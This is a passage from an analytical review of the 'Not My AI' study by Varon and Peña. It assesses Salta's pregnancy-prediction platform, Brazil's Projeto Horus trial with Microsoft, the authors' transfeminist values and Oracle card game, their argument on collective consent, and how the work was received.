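A competent developer could fix the leak and, given enough time, collect better data, but Varon and Peña's main objections would still apply. They point out that the pregnancy database contained only girls and women, "as if a child could be conceived without a sperm", and argue that this blames girls for unwanted pregnancies.

The objection is strong because the ministry failed to collect data on fathers, contraception or violence. A model of pregnancy has to use girls' records, but without this other data it could identify causes only in the girl, her home and her neighbourhood. Pedace and colleagues also criticise the project for ignoring the responsibility of the men and boys involved.

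The point is most serious for the youngest girls. Varon and Peña argue that a pregnancy at 10 or a little older could result only from sexual violence, so a high score would amount to predicting that a child will be raped. Such a warning could protect her only if someone looked at the men around her, which the platform was not designed to do.

Varon and Peña also connect the platform to the fight over abortion. Urtubey's television appearance came in the week Congress opened hearings on legalisation, and the programme showed him on a split screen beside the protests. They argue that prediction gave opponents of abortion "the perfect excuse" to call legalisation unnecessary. Urtubey did oppose legalisation, as did Carlos Abeleira, the minister for early childhood and Pablo's brother. But Varon and Peña quote nobody who used the platform as an argument against the bill. Davancens had also described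 the model in November 2017, months before the hearings. Opponents of abortion may have found the platform useful, but the ministry is unlikely to have built it to defeat the bill.

The role of CONIN, a foundation that works on child malnutrition, is harder to establish. Its founder, the paediatrician Abel Albino, campaigned against legal abortion, sex education in schools and contraception. In their 2019 article for GISWatch, Peña and Varon wrote that the ministry had worked with CONIN for years "to prepare this system". In *Not My AI* they replaced "prepare" with "showcase", which gives CONIN a much smaller role, and didn't explain the change. WIRED makes the strongest claim, that CONIN was "behind the technology, along with Microsoft".

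Hagerty and colleagues are more careful than Varon and Peña. They list CONIN as one of three civil-society partners, with the UN children's agency UNICEF and the housing charity Techo, and leave open whether CONIN's staff collected the pregnancy data. Varon and Peña omit the other two partners, which makes the project look more like an anti-abortion venture than the evidence warrants. Hagerty and colleagues also see the platform as a continuation of *puericultura*, an early twentieth-century branch of eugenics that tried to improve the population by supervising mothers. Both involve close monitoring of poor mothers, but Hagerty and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows how far Albino was personally involved.

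### What the information requests revealed about Projeto Horus

In September 2019, Brazil's Ministry of Citizenship and Microsoft signed an agreement for a proof of concept of Horus, which lasted six months from 23 September. The first test city was Campina Grande, in the north-eastern state of Paraíba. Horus was meant to help the early-childhood programme Criança Feliz (Happy Child) by detecting "situations of social vulnerability". The agreement cites Microsoft's experience in Salta, and officials from Salta attended the kick-off meeting. But the passages that Varon and Peña quote don't mention teenage pregnancy, so LIAA's findings about Salta don't automatically apply to Horus.

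In reply to information requests, the ministry listed three data sources: the national social-assistance system (SUAS), the Cadastro Único register of low-income families, and CADSUAS, another social-assistance database. It had "no information regarding the margin of error". On 18 December 2020 it wrote that Criança Feliz was not using the technology, and that it therefore couldn't supply statistics on its use and effectiveness.

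Varon and Peña rightly find this unacceptable, since the work plan had made both the ministry and Microsoft responsible for evaluating the results. They suggest that the government kept no record of any results. The trial may also have collapsed before it produced any, or officials may not have searched thoroughly.

The agreement involved no payment, and in it Microsoft disclaimed responsibility for "losses and damages of any kind", including those arising from the legality or reliability of the data that others used. Suppliers often write such terms into trial agreements, but here the data described poor families who had no say in the terms. An interview with a Microsoft representative fell through after Varon and Peña sent their questions.

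The Oppressive AI study calls the trial "digital colonialism". Its case relies heavily on unanswered questions, such as whether Microsoft had access to the databases and trained its own systems on them. The public deserved answers, but the lack of them doesn't show that Microsoft took the data.

### Did the platform spread, and is it still running?

*Not My AI* describes the platform as "now being deployed" in the Argentine provinces of La Rioja, Chaco and Tierra del Fuego, and as implemented in La Guajira, Colombia. The Colombian claim has no source, because its footnote links to a Brazilian statistics page about Campina Grande. This looks like an editing slip, since the next footnote, which does concern Campina Grande, has the same link.

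Other accounts are more cautious. Eticas Foundation lists the same three provinces, plus Tucumán and La Guajira, but says all five were negotiating with Salta to adopt the system. Hagerty and colleagues, citing a 2019 newspaper article, write that Salta had shared it with other provinces and with Colombia, where there were plans to deploy it.

The best evidence that another government used Salta's platform concerns Tierra del Fuego. Varon and Peña cite a Salta government announcement that Tierra del Fuego was applying the platform in its social policy. But the announcement dates from May 2016, before Salta had finished collecting the data for its pregnancy model, so Tierra del Fuego may have adopted only the older tools for collecting and managing social data. Salta clearly promoted its platform elsewhere, but there is no good evidence that another government used it to predict pregnancies.

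What happened in Salta itself is also unclear. Feminist activists published an open letter within days of Urtubey's broadcast, and journalists uncovered the model's variables and the partners' links to the Catholic Church. WIRED says their work amounted to a "grassroots audit" and calls their resistance effective. They certainly brought the system to national attention, but it's hard to say that they stopped it, because the same article acknowledges that nobody knew whether the province had suspended the programme. Pedace and colleagues observe that little seems to have been heard of the grand claims since the provincial government changed in 2019. There are no official figures on the platform's accuracy or outcomes.

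### Does it tick all the boxes?

Varon and Peña give the Salta platform and Horus a single verdict, that "it ticks all the boxes". Salta comes close to ticking them all. It clearly involved surveillance of the poor, since the fieldwork concentrated on poor districts. Hagerty and colleagues describe a published demonstration in which one of the Abeleira brothers opened a record at random for a journalist. It showed a pregnant 16-year-old's medical treatments, schooling and living conditions. The missing questions about men and contraception support the "patriarchal by design" category, and the unpublished databases and results support "lack of transparency". But Salta was more open than Chile in one respect, because a Microsoft employee put the method online, and only then could LIAA find the errors.

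The best evidence of data extractivism comes from other researchers. Ortiz Freuler and Iglesias reported that the data was on a server outside Argentina, and Eticas Foundation writes that Microsoft had full access to the database. Ministry officials said the storage complied with the law.

The charge of embedded racism is only partly supported. The model used ethnicity and country of origin, and the ministry also collected data in an area where most people belonged to the Indigenous Wichí community. Zuazo (2018), in *Algorithms and inequalities*, objected that the model reproduced a prejudice linking pregnancy to poverty and to the supposed promiscuity of certain ethnic groups. That suspicion is reasonable, but nobody has published the scores by ethnicity needed to test it. The charge of automating neoliberal policies is also only partly supported. The platform targeted individuals, but Varon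 and Peña offer no evidence that Salta wanted to cut spending. Their quotation about "optimize resources" comes from the Brazilian agreement.

Varon and Peña offer no evidence of precarious labour. They don't discuss who employed the fieldworkers who went from house to house, or on what terms, though these are the obvious workers to ask about.

The case that every charge applies to Horus is much weaker. The databases and the ministry's replies support the charges of surveillance of the poor and lack of transparency, and the agreement's language is consistent with the charge of targeting. The extractivism charge depends on questions that Microsoft and the ministry didn't answer. Varon and Peña present no evidence of racism, sexism or precarious labour specific to the Brazilian trial.

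## What do the authors propose instead, and how was the work received?

Varon and Peña want the people a technology will affect to help decide what it is for, and to build their own values into it from the start. They don't offer a better risk score for Chile or Salta. *Not My AI* argues that AI can carry transfeminist values just as many algorithms now carry "profit, addiction, consumerism and racism". These values include agency, accountability, consent, non-binarism, decentralisation, cooperation and empathy. To guide the design process, Varon and Peña recommend the Design Justice Network's principles, which put the people designers usually marginalise at the centre of the work.

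Varon and Peña don't spell out what most of these values would require of a working system. Some are easy to translate into a design. A non-binary benefits form, for instance, wouldn't make applicants choose between two genders. But the values can conflict. A hundred local systems would be more decentralised than one national system, though a journalist or a court might find them harder to hold to account. They don't rank the values or explain how a community should choose between them.

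### The Oracle for Transfeminist Technologies

The values come from workshops with a card game, the Oracle for Transfeminist Technologies. The game began in November 2017, when Coding Rights held a small side event at a symposium on AI and inclusion in Rio de Janeiro to discuss what a feminist algorithm would look like. Varon told the magazine Ding that they avoided the word "inclusion" because it can mean joining something that other people have designed from their own perspective. Participants wrote values on sticky notes, which became cards over a series of later workshops. Varon led the project with Sasha Costanza-Chock and the designer Clara Juliano.

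The game has five decks:

- values, such as consent or pleasure
- everyday objects, such as bread or a drum
- bodies and territories, which ask players to think about who they are and where they live
- situations, which turn the goals of the Feminist Principles of the Internet, a collectively written charter, into problems to solve
- jokers, which ask whether the imagined technology should exist at all, and whose lives or history it might erase

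The joker deck draws on the ideas of the Brazilian indigenous leader Ailton Krenak and applies the study's question, "should it be built?", to the players' own inventions.

According to the website for Coding Rights' game, *The Oracle for Transfeminist Technologies*, each player gets a reminder of who they are, an object, two values and a situation. They must then invent a future technology that takes the form of the object, embodies both values and addresses the situation, without worrying about whether it is possible.

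In one workshop, public servants from nine Brazilian ministries and members of cooperatives came up with a pair of "decolonial sandals". The sandals would connect the wearer with the ancestral practices of the land underfoot, in this case a quilombo, a community founded by people who had escaped slavery. If a cooperative sold them, the buyer would also learn the history of the community and its handicrafts.

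Part of this is feasible, since a cooperative could attach a record of a product's history to the product. But a developer would still need to know who writes the history, where the data is kept and what happens when community members disagree. The Oracle doesn't include a specification, a budget or a tested system, and it doesn't give Chile's ministry a way to find children who need help. Varon claims only that the game can be a first step towards something feasible and can show people of any background that they have a role in design.

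It would be useful to know whether playing the game changes what people later build. *AI Future Envisioning with PLACARD* (2024) describes a focus group that used value, object, body-and-territory and situation cards. The organisers planned to have participants design a technology without AI and then revise it with AI. This is a good way to make people ask what AI adds, although it still tests imagination rather than a finished product.

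### Can someone who needs a benefit refuse?

Consent is the value that the authors have worked out in most detail. They began with Peña and Varon (2019), in *Consent to our Data Bodies*, which takes lessons for data protection from feminist theory. Varon and Peña (2021), in *Artificial intelligence and consent*, then applied the idea to the digital welfare state. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

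1. Valid consent makes acceptable something that would otherwise be wrong, such as using a person's data.
2. Consent is valid only if the person has the power to refuse. Feminists developed this point mainly in debates about sex, and the writer Sara Ahmed describes subordination as being "deprived of no".
3. People who must hand over data to get a benefit they need can't realistically refuse.
4. AI makes matters worse, because the agency itself may not know what the system will infer from the data or how others will use it later.
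5. The signature therefore doesn't justify the use of the data, but it makes the use look justified. In this way individual consent helps to legitimise data extractivism.

In their conclusion, Varon and Peña follow the legal scholar Julie Cohen, who thinks privacy depends on a person's social and material surroundings and isn't something individuals can manage alone. They go further than many critics of online consent, who would be satisfied with shorter privacy policies or separate choices for each use of the data. A clearer form doesn't help a mother who will lose her income if she doesn't sign it.

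Their Colombian example fits the argument well. People in SISBÉN, the household-ranking system, must agree to share their data with other databases or risk losing social benefits. The Chilean example is weaker. A family can turn down the childhood office's help, although the sample refusal letter includes a declaration that it decided "in full knowledge of the potential benefits of this service". Varon and Peña don't show that a family that refuses loses any other benefit. The bigger problem with SAN is that the ministry calculates the score before anyone contacts the family, so neither signing nor refusing can prevent it. This absence of consent is arguably worse than a forced signature, but it calls for a different remedy.

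The best reply to the article is that public services don't usually need people's consent to use their data. Under Article 6 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a government can process data without consent to meet a legal duty or carry out a task in the public interest, and Brazilian law is similar. A tax office couldn't function if people could withhold their records. In child protection, the adult who refuses may be the person endangering the child. The GDPR's preamble advises against relying on consent where there is a clear imbalance of power, with public authorities as the main example. On this view, Varon and Peña have shown only that welfare agencies should stop asking for meaningless signatures and rely on a law that limits what they may do.

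Varon and Peña anticipate this reply and ask whose interest is served by a system that automates historical inequalities. That answer is inadequate because it assumes that the system does automate inequality. But they have a point about who decides, since a public-interest test offers little protection if the ministry that wants the system also decides what the public interest is. Chile's 2022 law gave the use of a targeting instrument a firmer legal basis without giving the families on the list any more say over it.

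Varon and Peña propose collective consent, which a community could give, withhold or later withdraw. They base it on the UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples (2007), under which a state needs an indigenous people's free, prior and informed consent before relocating them, and ask why the same idea shouldn't extend to AI systems. The difficulty is finding someone who can consent for the group. Many indigenous peoples have their own governing institutions, but Chilean parents whose children have high scores do not, and most don't know they are a group. The article doesn't explain who would represent them or what would happen to a family that disagreed with the majority. In a footnote, the authors acknowledge a more radical objection, that their model leaves one side merely "giving consent" to an encounter it should have helped to shape.

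### Who has used the study?

Juliana Guerra makes the most substantial use of the work in *Towards a feminist framework for AI development*, written for Derechos Digitales. She starts from Varon and Peña's questions about why a system should exist and who profits from it. She then reviews the Oracle and the seven categories alongside other feminist principles, and draws on interviews with seven women who work in AI or data science. She produces a guide in which developers first identify a community's needs and then decide whether an AI system is the best way to meet them with the resources available. This adds a comparison with alternatives, which the seven categories lack.

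Guerra also departs from Varon and Peña in finding it "practically impossible to imagine feminist principles embedded in a code", and she concentrates on the working practices around the code. Her interviews give some support for this caution. Fernanda Carles, an engineer in Paraguay, mentored a start-up whose app was meant to combat gender violence but collected so much information that it was invasive, and the team had to change it completely.

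Guerra quotes one of the study's weaker claims without challenging it. In the consent article, Varon and Peña write that "every project feeds databases and provides intelligence for machine learning systems" of companies such as Microsoft and IBM. They cite no source, and *Not My AI* had left open whether Microsoft had trained its systems on poor people's data.

Much of the other attention came through the authors' own connections. Derechos Digitales is Peña's former employer, and the Carr Center, which published the authors' summary, had given Varon a fellowship. Varon also co-wrote the 2024 policy brief for T20 Brasil, which presents the framework after a series of headlines about AI harms, including WIRED's story about Salta and reports on face recognition that misgenders trans people. The brief uses the framework to illustrate a general argument and doesn't assess any of these systems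 category by category.

The work also attracted interest from further away. *Data Justice Stories* (2022), a collection of case studies, profiles Coding Rights and describes notmy.ai as a toolkit for feminist and anti-colonial movements. The US Social Science Research Council listed the Carr Center summary, *Not My A.I.*, on its Just Tech site in November 2022. WIRED and New York University's Center for Human Rights and Global Justice both published articles in 2022 on systems from the case studies. Those articles show that the systems attracted international attention, but they don't show that anyone adopted the framework.

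*Reimagining Data Work* (2026), which presents participatory annotation workshops as a feminist practice, lists the consent article in its bibliography. This shows that the article still circulates among researchers, but a bibliography entry is weak evidence of influence. A real application of the ideas would collect evidence under each of the seven headings for a system that Varon and Peña hadn't studied. Guerra's guide comes closest, but it is for building new systems, not judging existing ones.

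### Objections from rival approaches

Other approaches to AI accountability suggest several objections to the study, though these are not direct replies to it. Auditors could object that Varon and Peña move too quickly past the question of whether a system works. According to *Open Veins of Algorithmic Auditing* (2026), researchers have documented 234 public-sector algorithms in Latin America and the Caribbean, but with a few exceptions, the number evaluated is "approximately zero". Without evaluations, critics can only guess at the harm a system does, and the government can keep making impressive claims about it.

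In Salta, LIAA's technical criticism did more than any argument about patriarchy to discredit the platform's accuracy, which supports the auditors. The Chilean case supports Varon and Peña, because the government commissioned an audit and then refused to publish it. Audits also tend to start once a system exists. The two approaches are more compatible than either side's rhetoric suggests, because people can ask whether a system is needed before a ministry pays for it, and auditors can test it if the ministry goes ahead.

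Defenders of human rights object to the conclusion in *Not My AI* that even a human-rights approach would "fall short" of dismantling interlocking oppressions. *Ensamblajes algorítmicos del poder* also criticises AI from a decolonial feminist position, but it puts human rights at the core of AI governance, so a feminist critique of power doesn't have to treat rights as secondary. Rights also come with courts and legal duties, even if access to them is unequal, whereas the seven categories give a family no legal basis for challenging its score.

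The closest alternative is data feminism, developed by the US scholars Lauren Klein and Catherine D'Ignazio. Its seven principles are to examine power, challenge it, question binaries and hierarchies, value emotion and bodily experience, pay attention to context, draw on many perspectives and show whose labour a system depends on. In *Data Feminism for AI*, Klein and D'Ignazio (2024) apply these principles to AI and propose two possible additions, on the environment and consent. They cite Coding Rights' website as an example of feminist work by civil society but don't discuss the notmy.ai study.

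The Oppressive AI framework and data feminism overlap heavily. Both deal with hidden labour, gender binaries and the concentration of power, and Klein and D'Ignazio share Varon and Peña's worry that ordinary ideas of consent focus too much on the individual. Varon and Peña included mining and other resource extraction in 2021, three years before Klein and D'Ignazio proposed a principle on the environment. The main difference is that data feminism is meant to guide people who work with data, including those who want to refuse such work, while the Oppressive AI categories are meant to help outsiders question a government.

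In their work on data feminism, Klein and D'Ignazio also say more about what a good system might do. They point out that landlords can use automated screening to learn a great deal about tenants, while tenants can find out little about a landlord's history of unfair evictions. They want AI that gives tenants more power. This example makes Varon and Peña's idea of a system that exposes the powerful easier to picture.

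### Influence on policy and later work

The study is hard to credit with any change in policy. The Projeto Horus trial ended in 2020, before the report came out, and the governor who promoted the Salta platform had also left office by then. Chile's 2022 law moved policy in the opposite direction. The workshop with staff from nine Brazilian ministries did bring the authors' ideas into government, but its known result is the sandals rather than a new rule or a cancelled contract.

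In August 2026, Coding Rights still described notmy.ai as "an ongoing project" and invited people to add cases to its map. The project page doesn't give a current number of cases or the date of the latest addition, so the last firm count is 24, from April 2021. The authors had planned more workshops, more case studies and translations into Spanish and Portuguese. At least part of the Spanish version was published, because Guerra links to it. There has been more activity around the Oracle, including a Portuguese print run and an installation at the Haus der Kulturen der Welt, an arts centre in Berlin.

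Varon has since moved away from the idea of a transfeminist AI. She wrote *The compost engineers and/sus saberes lentos* (2024) with Lucía Egaña Rojas, whose speculative writing workshop had helped to inspire the Oracle. Peña was not an author. The work argues that the term "artificial intelligence" is a poor fit for feminist technology, and traces the images behind the term to Western science fiction and its colonial fantasies, such as the explorer who treats an inhabited land as empty.

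Instead of AI, they propose "compost engineers", their name for technology that works at the pace of soil and fungi and helps to restore damaged land. *Saberes lentos*, in the title, means "slow knowledge". They interviewed a biotechnologist at the Fungi Foundation, the director of a rural arts and science station, and an artist and technologist. They also outline a prototype, covering its infrastructure, the models to train and a pilot phase. The prototype is closer to a design than anything in the Oracle, but it is still a proposal. Its purpose is to reconnect people with decision-making in nature, and it doesn't address how a welfare office should decide whom to help.
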